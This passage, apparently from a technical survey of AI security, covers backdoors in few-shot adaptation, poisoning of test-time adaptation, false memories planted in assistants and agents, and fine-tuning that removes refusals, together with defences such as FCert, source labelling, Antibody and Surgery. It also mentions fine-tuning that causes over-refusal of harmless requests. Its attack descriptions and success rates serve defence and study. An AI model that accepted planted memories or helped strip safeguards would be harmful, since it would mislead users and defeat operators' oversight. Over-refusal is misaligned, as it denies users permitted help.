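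Liu and colleagues designed an attack that avoids both problems. The attacker creates a small patch that moves any image's features far from their normal values, then makes faint changes to every adaptation image. These changes move the features of target-class images towards those of the patch and the features of all other images away from them. All the labels remain correct. The patch does not appear in the adaptation examples, so the user could see it only when the attacker uses the backdoor.

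The experiments used mini-ImageNet with five examples of each of five classes. In the first row below, the user trains only a new output layer on top of a fixed network.

| Adaptation method | Best older attack's success | New attack's success | Clean accuracy without attack | Clean accuracy after new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New output layer (Baseline++) | 69.8% | 89.1% | 71.4% | 65.5% |
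| MAML | 77.1% | 81.2% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| Prototype network | 21.1% | 60.1% | 69.9% | 61.6% |

Without an attack, models gave the target label to 17% to 19% of images with the patch, about what guessing would produce. Prototype networks were again the most resistant. The new attack reduced accuracy on clean images by two to eight percentage points, but users could measure this drop only if they had also adapted the model to clean examples.

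With a single example per class, the attack still succeeded 77.1% of the time against the output-layer method. The backdoor also persisted through further training, with attack success still above 80% after ten passes over clean versions of the original examples and at 77.5% after ten passes over examples from another dataset. A user who suspects this kind of backdoor is better off discarding the adapted version and adapting the shared model again using clean examples. Continuing to train the backdoored version saves little time, because adapting to 25 images is quick.

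The attack depends on two strong assumptions: the attacker has the same pre-trained model as the user, and can alter every adaptation image. Altering every image is realistic if the user downloads a ready-made set from one website, but much less so if the images come from several places. Mixing sources is therefore an easy precaution, although Liu and colleagues did not test how quickly the attack weakens as clean images are added.

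### Trimming extreme distances

The trimmed mean, described earlier as a way to combine updates, can also limit the influence of a few bad examples. Suppose a new image lies at distances 2, 3, 3, 4 and 20 from the five stored examples of its class, and someone has tampered with the last example. The plain average is 6.4. The trimmed mean drops the smallest and largest distances and gives 3.3, close to the average of 3 for the four genuine examples.

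*FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) turns this idea into a classifier with a mathematical guarantee. For each class, FCert sorts the K distances from smallest to largest, drops K′ from each end and averages the rest. It then chooses the class with the smallest average. It drops the small distances because an attacker can also make an image in the wrong class look very similar to the input.

To derive the guarantee, suppose the attacker can change up to T examples in each class, in any way at all, where T is no larger than K′. The attacker does most damage to the correct class by taking its T nearest examples and moving them beyond the farthest one. FCert discards as many distances as before, so the ones it averages shift T places up the sorted list. Writing d₁ for the smallest distance and d_K for the largest, the class's trimmed average can then rise to at most

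(d_{K′+1+T} + … + d_{K−K′+T}) / (K − 2K′)

For a rival class, the worst case is a shift of T places down the list. If the chosen class's highest possible average is below the lowest possible average of every rival, changing T examples per class cannot alter the answer.

If the chosen class has the distances above and the nearest rival class has distances of 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11, FCert with K′ = 1 cannot guarantee the answer against one altered example per class (T = 1). The chosen class's average distance could rise to (3 + 4 + 20)/3 = 9, while the rival's could fall to (7 + 8 + 9)/3 = 8. With K′ = 2, FCert uses only the middle distance, which could rise to 4 for the chosen class and fall to 8 for the rival, so the answer is safe against one altered example per class. It is not safe against two, because the chosen class's middle distance could then rise to 20.

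The operator can run this check on examples that an attacker may already have altered. If the check passes for T = 1 and the attacker has altered at most one example per class, the clean examples would have given the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, because the guarantee covers only tampering. Wang and colleagues also prove that the guarantee is as strong as it can be without further assumptions. If the attacker can alter one more example, some attack can always change the answer or produce a tie.

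The limit was sharp in an experiment with 15 photographs of each of 15 bird species, where FCert dropped five distances from each end. Accuracy was 98.0% without an attack, 97.4% with two altered photographs per species and 94.0% with four, but it fell to 53.6% with six and to zero with eight. In other tests, FCert was about as accurate as standard methods when there was no attack, and took about as long to run. It also worked on text, using features from Google's and OpenAI's commercial interfaces.

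FCert would not stop the backdoor attack by Liu and colleagues, which alters every example. It also assumes that the base model is sound, and Wang and colleagues leave backdoors for future work. The reviewers who accepted the paper for a security conference doubted that such poisoning is common. Their doubt is reasonable when a user photographs five objects at home, but less so when a user collects examples from strangers.

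FCert compares each input with stored examples, so it does not directly suit systems that adapt by changing weights. An older method called DPA works for those systems. It splits the examples into separate groups, adapts one version of the model to each, and takes a vote among their outputs. Each altered example can affect only one group, and so only one vote. With five versions, a unanimous result holds even if two examples are altered, but one altered example can change a three-to-two result. However, each version adapts to only a fifth of the examples, and the service has to adapt and run five models instead of one. Wang and colleagues found that FCert gave stronger protection than DPA when both compared stored features.

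### The cost to users with few or unusual examples

FCert needs at least 2T + 1 examples per class to drop T distances from each end. With one or two examples, it cannot drop any and gives no protection. With three or four, it can withstand one bad example, and with five it can withstand two. Collecting more examples is the best remedy, but users who adapt a model from one photograph usually have no others.

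Trimming can also discard genuine examples. Suppose, as an invented example, that someone enrols five photographs in a face recogniser, three without glasses and two with them. A new photograph of them in glasses is at distance 1 from the two with glasses, 8 from the three without, and 6 from all five photographs of a colleague. Their average distance is 5.2, which is lower than the colleague's, so the system recognises them. With K′ = 2, only the middle distance counts, which is 8, so the system chooses the colleague. The benchmarks showed little loss of accuracy overall, but Wang and colleagues did not measure the effect on unusual users separately. People whose appearance, handwriting or voice varies a lot would be most at risk.

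A service can avoid this by storing the two kinds of photograph as separate classes that lead to the same name. Each group then needs at least three examples for protection against one bad one. It can also trim less when all the examples come from a trusted camera. The setting should depend on how many examples an outsider could have supplied, which suggests the following procedure:

1. Record where each example came from, and treat everything from one sender, website or dataset as if one person controlled it.
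2. Decide how many examples per class, T, to accept from any one outside source, and ask the user for at least 2T + 1 altogether.
3. Show the user the examples with their labels. This catches crude mistakes, though not finely crafted images.
4. Where the design allows it, calculate the guarantee for each answer. If it fails and the answer matters, for example because it would unlock a door, ask for another form of confirmation.
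5. Keep the original examples, so that the service can remove a bad one and adapt again.

The procedure assumes that outside sources do not work together. If two might, T has to cover both.

### Adapting to other people's inputs

Some systems adapt without labelled examples. In *test-time adaptation*, a model adjusts to the inputs it receives, such as images from a new camera that look unlike its training data. It may do this by changing its parameters to make its answers more confident. If the service processes several users' inputs in one batch, each user's inputs become adaptation examples for the others in the batch.

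The link between users is often batch normalisation. For each internal signal h, the network computes

z = (h − μ)/σ

where μ and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation over the whole batch. Suppose four inputs produce the values 1, 2, 3 and 2. The mean is 2, so the third input is above average. If the sender of the fourth input raises its value to 10, the mean becomes 4 and the third input is now below average, although nobody has touched it.

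*Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) uses this effect to build a backdoor-like attack. The attacker submits slightly altered images to the service so that other users' images receive the attacker's chosen label only if they contain a trigger, which could be a sticker on an object the victim photographs. The attacker needs the original model's weights, which may be public, but doesn't need to know the adaptation method or see anyone else's inputs. Because the model was clean before deployment, the checks on the starting model described earlier would have found nothing.

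The tests covered three sets of artificially degraded photographs, five adaptation methods and two triggers. About 5% of the inputs were victims' images with the trigger. Across all 30 combinations, the attack made the model give the chosen label to 67% to 97% of these images, compared with less than 4% without an attack. An operator tracking how often the service gave each label would probably have missed the attack. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 images, the mix of labels stayed much closer to normal than under an older attack that targeted whole classes.

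Three existing defences were not enough:

- Some methods ignore inputs on which the model is uncertain. This did not help, because the model was more certain about the attacker's images than about ordinary ones.
- Replacing the batch mean with a median still left attack success at around 80%. The attacker crafted the images on the original model with ordinary averages, and they worked against the median too.
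- Averaging the model's weights over time reduced attack success to about 13%. It rose again to about 41% when the attacker also blurred, cropped and flipped the images.

Nguyen and Nguyen did not design the attack to defeat weight averaging, so 41% is probably not the most that an attacker could achieve.

A more reliable solution is to stop users from sharing a batch. The service can calculate the normalisation statistics separately for each user and keep a separate copy of the parameters that adaptation changes. In the methods tested here, those are only the scaling and shifting parameters of the normalisation layers, which take up little storage. Without separate copies, an attacker's influence could reach users in later batches, because the service carries its updates forward from one batch to the next. Chat assistants are less exposed to attacks through shared batch statistics, since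 their networks usually normalise each piece of text separately, but any service that updates shared parameters from live traffic could still pass an attacker's influence to later users.

With separate batches, a user who sends one image at a time gives the service too little data for a reliable mean. The service can use fixed statistics from training for that user, but this loses some of the benefit of adaptation. A hostile image that a user unknowingly submits can still affect that user's later results, but it can no longer affect anyone else's.

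## Protecting the profile and memory that personalise an assistant

A chat assistant with memory usually keeps a separate record for each user, so one user's input cannot disturb another's results through a shared batch. Outsiders can still reach the record indirectly. For example, when a user asks the assistant to summarise a web page, the page's author may be able to add a sentence to what the assistant remembers about that user.

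### How a false memory outlives its conversation

A false memory does harm only if the assistant stores it, retrieves it in a later conversation and then uses it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe these stages with two equations. Let M be the stored memory, x the user's message and d a document that comes with it. After the conversation, the memory is

M′ = M ∪ W(x, d, M)

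where W is the process that decides what to store. When the user later sends a new message x′, the answer is

y = G(x′, R(x′, M′))

where R selects memories and G is the language model. The document d does not appear in the second equation. Its author may have taken the page down by then, but the false sentence is still in M′ and can affect any number of later answers. An ordinary prompt injection, by contrast, stops working once the hostile text is out of the prompt.

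In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) identify four ways an assistant can write to its memory. It may obey an explicit instruction to remember something, follow a standing rule to save whatever seems relevant, summarise a long conversation, or turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. Only an attack through the first route needs text that looks like a command. In one of their examples, a network guide describes re-entering a password at a certain web address as standard procedure. An assistant that saves relevant facts may store this as company policy, although the address belongs to the attacker.

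One taxonomy of agent memory security lists nine weaknesses and six classes of attack. Some weaknesses are in the models, which do not reliably separate instructions from data or track where a sentence came from. Others come from vague rules about what to save and from software that stores entries without checking them. Stored procedures are the most dangerous entries to poison because the agent follows their steps directly. Some agents also refine a procedure each time it runs without an error, and may build later steps around the attacker's.

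### How often each stage succeeds

Pulipaka and colleagues tested 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. The memory was meant to change the assistant's answers in 500 pairs and an agent's tool use in the other 200. The attacker controlled only the document and used one reusable piece of text, which a language model had refined by trial and error.

The table covers assistants that write their own memory. "Used" is the share of cases in which a false memory affected behaviour after the system retrieved it for a related request.

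| Model | Stored, to change answers | Used in answers | Stored, to change actions | Used in actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 85% | 88.5% | 80% |

The study's main figures, 99.8% for GPT-5.5 and 95% for Kimi, cover only the storage of memories meant to change answers. When a separate program decided what to store, the figures fell to 75.0% for GPT-5.5 and 78.8% for Kimi.

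The model that selected memories for each conversation picked the false memory 90% to 98% of the time when the user's request was related to it, and 3% to 18% otherwise. Across all three stages, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations when it targeted the assistant's answers, and in 3% to 66% when it targeted the assistant's actions. It succeeded at most 5% of the time when the request was unrelated.

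These rates depend on both the model and the software around it. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when Pulipaka and colleagues presented documents and memory tools to it the way Claude or Gemini does. They also tried 25 attacks on each of three public web interfaces. ChatGPT and Claude each stored 24 of the false memories, and Kimi stored 22. All 25 attacks had already worked in the laboratory, so the test shows that the results carry over to real products, but it doesn't show that 96% of new attacks would succeed.

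A false memory can also affect more than one conversation, so the risk in a single conversation clearly understates the total risk. For GPT-5.5, retrieval (92%) and use (54%) together give about a 50% chance of affecting any one related conversation. If conversations were independent, the chance of affecting at least one of four would be 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. The actual chance is probably lower, because a model that ignored a memory once is probably more likely to ignore it again, so the conversations are not fully independent.

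### Competition from genuine memories

Most users' memories already contain plenty of genuine entries, which can keep a false one from being retrieved. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, studied a hospital records assistant with one memory shared by all staff. The attacker, an ordinary user, tried to make questions about one patient return another patient's data. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with an empty memory and 6.67% of the time with six genuine entries, two of them about the same patient. The assistant retrieved only the three entries most similar to the question, and genuine entries took some of those places.

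That large effect comes from a small test that used older models, one pair of patients and one question. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader and more recent test. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked through a series of office, travel, banking or messaging tasks. A tool result in the first task contained a hostile instruction, for example to send $10 to a certain account, and the attacker did nothing further. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later task.

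| Memory system | Similar tasks, plain instruction | Similar tasks, refined instruction | Mixed tasks, after about 50 ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 45.7% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 24.7% | 30.1% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 16.7% | 50.5% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 14.5% | 39.8% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 38.7% | 66.7% | 45.2% |

In every system, the earlier conversations lowered the rates of retrieval and later success compared with the same mixed tasks without them. Letta retrieved the false memory in 8% of later tasks instead of 56%. But in the other four systems, the attack still succeeded in some later tasks. With Memora it succeeded in 5.3% of them, but a run had about 21 later tasks on average, so nearly half of the runs had at least one success. The genuine entries in the hospital test may have protected better because some concerned the patient under attack, while the conversations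 in MemoryDojo were about unrelated matters. A long history is therefore useful protection, but an operator can't rely on it.

The security of a memory system depends on what its searches return as well as what it stores. Graphiti stored the hostile text in nearly every run, but its searches return short facts about how things are related, which often left out the instruction. A-MEM and Memora return more of the original text, which made them more exposed but also helped them answer questions about the user's earlier conversations. They got 77% and 75% right, compared with 64% to 70% for the other three systems.

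False memories also spread, because an agent may retrieve one, act on it and then store a record of what it did, which acts as a new copy. With the refined instruction, 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved the false memory retrieved at least one of these copies, depending on the system. A copy can look like evidence that the user approved the practice before.

### Recommendation poisoning outside the laboratory

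Companies already try to plant memories in users' assistants for advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts that attempted this, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. The prompts were usually behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website, which opened the user's assistant with a ready-written request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also included a full advertisement.

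All the companies were real businesses, one of them a security vendor, and free software lets any website add such a button. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that treats a site as reliable may rely on comments strangers have posted there.

This is good evidence that people attempt memory poisoning, but it does not show how many attempts worked. Microsoft does not say how many users' recommendations changed, and notes that success varied between assistants and over time. Some behaviours previously reported in Copilot, its own assistant, no longer occurred.

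### Defences and what they cost

A developer can start by telling the assistant not to form memories from outside content. A simple instruction hardly helped GPT-5.5, which still stored 94.6% of the memories meant to change its answers. An instruction that Pulipaka and colleagues optimised automatically reduced the rate to 1.2% for GPT-5.5 and 6.2% for Kimi. When the attacker refined the hostile text against the new instruction, the rates rose to 15.2% and 64.6%. Combining the simple instruction with tags that mark outside content kept both models at or below 3.4% even then, but DeepSeek still stored 56.4%. Developers therefore have to test the wording on the model they use, and again when the model changes. In the tests, these defences interfered little with normal use, because the assistants still saved what users directly asked them to. They probably interfere more for users who want the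 assistant to pick up a flight time or a project deadline from a document.

Filters that look for hostile text offer weaker protection. Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt-injection detectors. The best caught 68% of the memory attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of attacks that contained recognisable signals such as commands, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts. Another detector flagged 53% of harmless inputs, which would make an assistant frustrating to use.

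Storing less also helps protect an assistant's memory. Dash and colleagues compared two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, running on the same model. HERMES saves more freely and puts its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. HERMES stored 67% of the false memories and OpenClaw stored 34%. Of the false memories each agent stored, 65% influenced a later session in HERMES and 17% did in OpenClaw. However, OpenClaw sometimes doesn't look up a genuine preference that would have helped.

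The remaining defences are supported mostly by reasoning rather than experiments. Dash and colleagues recommend recording where each memory came from but do not test whether this works, and MemoryDojo tests no defences.

The service records the source of each entry, labelling it as the user's own statement or as something from a file, email or web page, and gives outside entries less weight. The software must do this because the model cannot reliably tell sources apart. A cautious rule is to label an entry as outside material if any outside text was in the prompt when the assistant wrote it. This takes little storage, but it downgrades many genuine entries from conversations about documents. Copies must inherit the label, or a false memory will lose it the first time the agent acts on it. Text from the advertising buttons arrives in the box where the user normally types, so the service must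 also label anything a link has filled in as outside material.

Asking the user before storing a memory can stop an obviously odd entry, but frequent requests annoy people, who soon approve them without reading. The request should appear outside the chat, with the exact text and its source. In one class of attack that Dash and colleagues tested, the hostile text contains an instruction to treat a later common reply from the user, such as "yes", as permission. OpenClaw stored 68% of these memories and HERMES 76%. Assistants that build memory in the background have no natural moment to ask, so they could hold doubtful entries for later review. Asking only about entries that come from outside sources or concern money, passwords or contacts would reduce the number of requests.

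**Limiting what a memory may trigger.** A system could let a memory influence tone and topic but not supply a bank account, choose where files go or waive a security check. Software outside the model should enforce this when the agent calls a tool, since the model may already have accepted a false memory. This is the most valuable defence for agents, because false memories influenced 60% to 89% of related agent tasks once the system had retrieved them. It slows genuine routines, such as sending every invoice to the same accountant, unless the user approves the routine once in the account settings. It does not prevent biased recommendations, because the assistant can make them without calling a tool.

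**Expiry.** In MemoryDojo, the attack became less frequent in later sessions with four of the five systems, but stayed at about 15% of tasks with Letta, which supplies part of its memory in every session. Deleting entries after a fixed time would end such cases. But if a user has one related conversation a week, a 30-day limit still allows four, enough for a 94% chance of harm on the earlier estimate for GPT-5.5. Expiry also removes lasting facts such as an allergy, so it suits unconfirmed entries from outside sources better than statements from the user. The limit should run from when an entry first arrives, because if each use reset it, a false memory that kept being used would never expire. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tried trust scores that decline with age and found the threshold hard to set, because some settings rejected every entry and others missed subtle attacks.

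**Review and deletion.** Microsoft advises users to review their saved memories, delete any they don't recognise and consider clearing them all after clicking a suspicious link. Reviewing memories takes effort, and a false preference can look genuine. Clearing everything removes false memories more reliably, but it also removes useful personalisation. Because false memories spread, deleting one entry may leave copies behind. A service should record the source of each derived entry so that it can delete the copies and rebuild any summary that used them.

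### When the profile becomes an adapter

Where a hypernetwork generates the adapter, the profile itself becomes weights. The system of Tan and colleagues does this in three steps:

1. The base model summarises the user's history, and a search adds past interactions that resemble the current request.
2. A fixed text encoder turns the summary and those interactions into a single vector.
3. For each part of the model that receives an adapter, the hypernetwork combines this vector with a code for the part's position and outputs the adapter's two thin matrices.

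An encoder processes the profile text, and a hypernetwork generates the adapter from the encoder's output. This takes 0.57 seconds, compared with about 20 seconds to train an adapter. The profile's summary contributes most to accuracy. On tests with unfamiliar kinds of users, the system classified 58.1% of items correctly with the full profile, 56.2% with the summary alone and 53.8% with the past interactions alone, which was hardly better than the 53.2% of the model without personalisation.

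The phone design by Augenstein and colleagues uses the phone's own language model as the encoder. The phone generates the adapter once, or at long intervals, and stores it. It can then delete the hypernetwork's extra parameters to save space.

Tan and colleagues warn that somebody could craft a profile whose adapter subtly persuades or misleads the user, but they do not measure this risk. The success rate of such an attack is not established, and what follows is inference from the two designs.

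A stored adapter affects every answer, whereas a memory in the prompt mostly matters for related requests. A false preference could therefore influence more conversations if it is stored in an adapter. But one vector has to represent the whole profile, so it is unlikely to preserve an exact bank account number. It seems more likely to preserve a general liking for one brand or trust in one news source. If so, adapters are better suited to slow persuasion than to theft, and recommendation poisoning is the attack to expect.

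The defences would change as follows:

| Defence | Once the profile has become an adapter |
|---|---|
| Recording the source | Works only beforehand, when the service can leave outside entries out of the profile. The weights carry no labels |
| Asking the user first | Still works, if the user also sees the summary that enters the hypernetwork |
| Limiting what a memory may trigger | Rules based on an entry's source fail, because nobody can tell which entry led to an action. A rule that every new payee needs approval still works |
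| Expiry | Works only if the service generates a new adapter when an entry expires |
| Review and deletion | The user can read the profile but not the weights. Deletion has no effect on a stored adapter until the service replaces it |

The hypernetwork computes each adapter from the profile alone, not from the previous adapter. So if the service removes the false entry, its copies and any summary built from them, the new adapter will be the same as if the entry had never existed. This assumes that the hypernetwork is sound and that no federated user has tampered with it. The service also has to keep the profile text, just as it should keep labelled examples in case one turns out to be poisoned. A phone that has deleted the extra parameters must download them again.

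Fast generation also lets the service test suspect entries, which would be slow with trained adapters. The service can generate one adapter with the entry and one without it, then compare their answers to a fixed set of questions about products, news and security. For a profile of 40 entries, generating 40 adapters, each leaving out a different entry, would take about 23 seconds at the speed Tan and colleagues report, plus the time to answer the questions. The test could miss a false belief that several entries support, since removing one of them would change little.

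Augenstein and colleagues intend their adapters for lasting traits such as writing style, and leave facts needed for a particular request to the prompt. This division also makes sense for security, because facts that might lead to an action stay in readable text, where the service can check their source and the user can delete them. The adapter then needs only examples the user wrote as training data.

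## Controlling who may fine-tune and on what data

When a provider freezes its hypernetwork, a user's text can only change the mixture of existing building blocks. Fine-tuning access gives a customer much more freedom, because the customer chooses the training data and training can change almost any behaviour of the model, including its refusals. Most customers want harmless changes, such as making the model follow a house style or sort support tickets. The provider has to allow these changes without also providing a model that will help anyone write malware.

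### Three ways to lose the safeguards

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but later training can undo it, and some customers want to do so. Stanford HAI (2024), a research institute at Stanford University, warned in a policy brief that fine-tuning access brings a closed model much closer in risk to one with downloadable weights. The warning rested on an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Stanford HAI reported that ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to break the model's safeguards through the public fine-tuning service. The tuned model then agreed to write malware and hate speech. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, so the price is a poor guide to what such an attack would cost today.

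Other customers weaken refusals by accident. In the notation used earlier for backdoors, a training step on the customer's data, with loss L_c, changes the model's loss on refusals, L_r, by about −α ∇L_r · ∇L_c. If every example in the data rewards a direct answer, the two gradients can point in opposite directions, and the model gets worse at refusing. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that purely harmless examples can weaken the safeguards of models that already follow instructions. Training can also make a model refuse harmless requests more often. Customers are more likely to notice that because it spoils the product, while few think to test whether a model trained to sort tickets still refuses dangerous requests.

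In the third case, someone other than the customer has tampered with the data. A company may train on conversations it collected from the public, or on examples that a contractor wrote. The tampering may weaken refusals generally or plant a backdoor like those in third-party adapters. The customer is then a victim and needs to know what the provider found. A harmful upload does not prove bad intent, so a provider that closes the account without explanation may punish the wrong person.

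### Who suffers from a damaged copy

The provider normally trains an adapter or a separate copy of the model for each customer and leaves the base model unchanged. Harmful fine-tuning by one customer therefore doesn't affect other customers' models, and the provider can undo it by deleting that adapter or copy, which is much easier than removing a backdoor from a shared base model.

Malware or hate speech produced by a tuned copy may reach people who never had an account. If a customer tunes a copy on algebra for a homework helper, the training may remove safeguards that its pupils rely on. The provider may face legal claims because it usually hosts the tuned model. If the provider trains its next shared model on text from tuned copies, the damage can spread to other customers, which is another reason to leave such text out.

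### Accounts and uploads

The first control is to know who the customer is. OpenAI's *Safety checks* asks application developers to attach a stable identifier to each end user, so that OpenAI can block one person instead of a whole organisation. It also tells developers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts. Organisations in the life sciences can apply for less restricted access through a special programme.

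A provider can give verified customers more control over fine-tuning than new ones. New accounts could run small jobs with fixed settings, while verified organisations could upload more data and choose some settings. This would make deliberate abuse slower and easier to trace, although nobody has measured by how much. It would not help when an honest customer uploads bad data or an intruder takes over a trusted account.

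The second control is to screen the training data that customers upload. Microsoft documented such a check for its Azure service in 2025. If the data contains harmful content above a set severity, the job fails, the customer is not charged, and a message lists the categories of harm, such as violence or self-harm. That message helps a customer whose contractor has slipped harmful content into the data, but it also helps an attacker who is testing what gets through, so a provider should limit repeated attempts.

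Rejecting the whole file, as Microsoft does, is safer than deleting only the flagged examples. If a filter misses one harmful example in ten and an upload contains 500, deleting the flagged ones would leave 50 in the training data. In an experiment described below, 50 harmful examples among 1,000 raised the rate of harmful responses from 2% to 11%. Rejecting the file would keep out all 500, since the 450 flagged examples would be enough to trigger the rejection.

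Strict screening can also block honest customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports that OpenAI rejected a file as unsafe although its own moderation tool had flagged none of the entries, even at a very sensitive setting. This is one person's account, and the file may have had a problem the customer could not see. In either case, a provider should let customers appeal.

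Fine-tuning data can weaken a model's refusals without containing anything harmful, and no filter for harmful content will catch it. Screening examples one by one can also miss data that is harmful only as a whole, as *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) explains. The provider therefore needs controls that work after it has accepted a file.

### Hardening the base model in advance

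A provider can prepare the base model so that harmful training has less effect. The provider does this once, before any customer arrives, so the cost per customer is low. One method, Vaccine, disturbs the model's internal signals during safety training so that harmful data later shifts them less. Another, Booster, penalises the model if a simulated step of harmful training would make it much better at giving harmful answers.

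Hardening doesn't always help. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on four tasks, with harmful examples making up 20% of the training data. Without a defence, the tuned models gave harmful responses to 33.6% of malicious prompts on average. Booster lowered the rate to 19.0%, but Vaccine raised it to 40.9%. The protection is also static, so a customer who trains for long enough or in large enough steps may wear it away.

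### Antibody

Antibody, the method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, combines hardening with a constraint during the customer's training. The provider needs a set of harmful requests with refusals and another with harmful answers. The hardening stage minimises

L_align(θ) + λ₁ L_sharp(θ) + λ₂ L_refusal(θ_pert)

L_align is the loss on the refusals, as in ordinary safety training. L_sharp measures how much better at harmful answers the model could become through a small change in its weights:

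L_sharp(θ) = L_harm(θ) − min L_harm(φ), over all φ within a distance ρ of θ

Here L_harm is the loss on the harmful answers. Suppose it is 5. If some nearby set of weights would reduce it to 3, L_sharp is 2, and a customer could quickly lower the loss by fine-tuning. If the best nearby value is 4.9, L_sharp is 0.1, so harmful examples produce small gradients and training on them changes the model slowly. A model that already gave harmful answers could also have a low L_sharp, so L_align is meant to keep the model from giving such answers.

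Finding the exact minimum would take too much computation, so Antibody takes a single step of length ρ in the direction that reduces L_harm fastest. This step produces a slightly corrupted model, θ_pert, and L_refusal trains the original model so that the corrupted version still tends to refuse. The method resets λ₁ at each training step. It is zero when the refusal training alone reduces L_sharp by the required amount, and otherwise just large enough to make up the difference.

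The second stage takes place while the customer's data is training the model. For each request xᵢ with its answer yᵢ, Antibody computes a score

rᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / π(refusal | xᵢ)]

where π is the probability that the current model gives to an answer. A model with working safeguards finds a refusal more likely than a harmful answer, so harmful examples get low scores. The scores become weights that add up to 1 within each batch:

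wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ)

The model then takes a step in which each example counts according to its weight:

θ ← θ − η Σᵢ wᵢ ∇ℓᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the average loss per word on example i, η is the step size and τ controls how strongly the weights differ. As an invented example, take a batch with three ordinary examples that score 2, one harmful example that scores −2, and τ = 1. Ordinary training would give each of them a weight of 0.25. Antibody gives the ordinary ones about 0.33 each and the harmful one 0.006.

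Nguyen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, most of them school mathematics and the rest harmful. They then gave the tuned model 699 malicious prompts and used a moderation model to judge the responses.

| Harmful share of the data | Harmful responses, ordinary training | Harmful responses, Antibody | Maths accuracy, ordinary training | Maths accuracy, Antibody |
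|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 12.2% | 15.8% |
| 5% | 10.7% | 1.1% | 11.8% | 14.6% |
| 10% | 15.6% | 1.0% | 11.4% | 15.4% |
| 15% | 19.1% | 1.1% | 10.9% | 15.4% |
| 20% | 23.9% | 1.2% | 10.9% | 15.1% |
| 25% | 27.9% | 1.3% | 10.5% | 14.4% |

Llama-2-7B is poor at mathematics, but the pattern also held for Gemma-2-9B, a more capable model. With 20% harmful data, Antibody reduced harmful responses from 32.1% to 0.9%, and accuracy rose from 56.7% to 57.4%.

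With 20% harmful data, adding L_sharp cut harmful responses on Llama from 23.9% to 13.0% and accounted for all of the gain in accuracy. Adding the weights cut harmful responses to 4.4% but lowered accuracy by about two points. Adding L_refusal cut them to 1.2% and recovered part of the lost accuracy.

These are impressive results for narrow tasks. When the customer's data consisted of general instructions, 24.2% of responses were still harmful with Antibody, compared with 39.5% under ordinary training. Lisa, an older method that alternates between the customer's data and safety examples, reduced the figure to 11.4%. That test was a single run with 100 passes over the data. The length of training probably doesn't fully explain Antibody's weaker result, because in another test it stayed below 10% even after 100 passes. Open-ended instructions may also look more like harmful requests than algebra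 problems do.

Because the weights in a batch always add up to 1, a batch of only harmful examples would have as much influence as any other. The experiments used at most 25% harmful data. Screening most easily catches uploads that are mostly harmful, so a provider should use it together with Antibody. The weighting could also hurt legitimate customers in medicine or computer security. If the model tends to refuse their questions, it will give their examples low weights and learn little from them. Nguyen and colleagues did not test such data.

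### Surgery

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, leave the base model as it is and change only the customer's training run. Their method concerns attention heads, the parts of a language model that decide how strongly each word draws on the others. Many heads give a large share of their attention to one word, usually the first, regardless of its meaning. Researchers call this an attention sink. Let α_h be the average attention that head h gives to this word. Surgery compares its value for harmful answers and for refusals:

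d_h = α_h(harmful answers) − α_h(refusals)

It then minimises

f(w) + λ × (average of max(0, d_h) over all heads)

where f is the ordinary loss on the customer's data. A head with d_h = 0.02 adds to the penalty, and one with d_h = −0.02 adds nothing. Training therefore pushes heads towards negative values.

The idea is that heads with positive values are the ones that learn harmful behaviour. The evidence for this is thin. When Liu and colleagues raised the harmful share of the data from zero to 50% under Lisa, the number of such heads rose only from 553 to 580. The paper also contradicts itself about what happened when they switched off each group of heads. The case for Surgery rests on its results, which the table sets beside Antibody's for data that was 10% harmful:

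| | Antibody | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Llama3-8B-Instruct |
| What training changes | An adapter | All the weights |
| Harmful responses, ordinary training | 15.6% | 27.6% |
| Harmful responses, with the defence | 1.0% | 8.9% |
| Maths accuracy, ordinary training | 11.4% | 64.7% |
| Maths accuracy, with the defence | 15.4% | 68.5% |

Antibody removed a larger share of the harmful responses, but the models and training settings differ too much to rank the two methods. Surgery's results also held steady as the proportion of harmful training data grew, with 9.3% harmful responses when 20% of the data was harmful. On clean mathematics data, Surgery reduced the rate of harmful responses from 15.1% to 5.5%, which matters for customers who upload nothing harmful.

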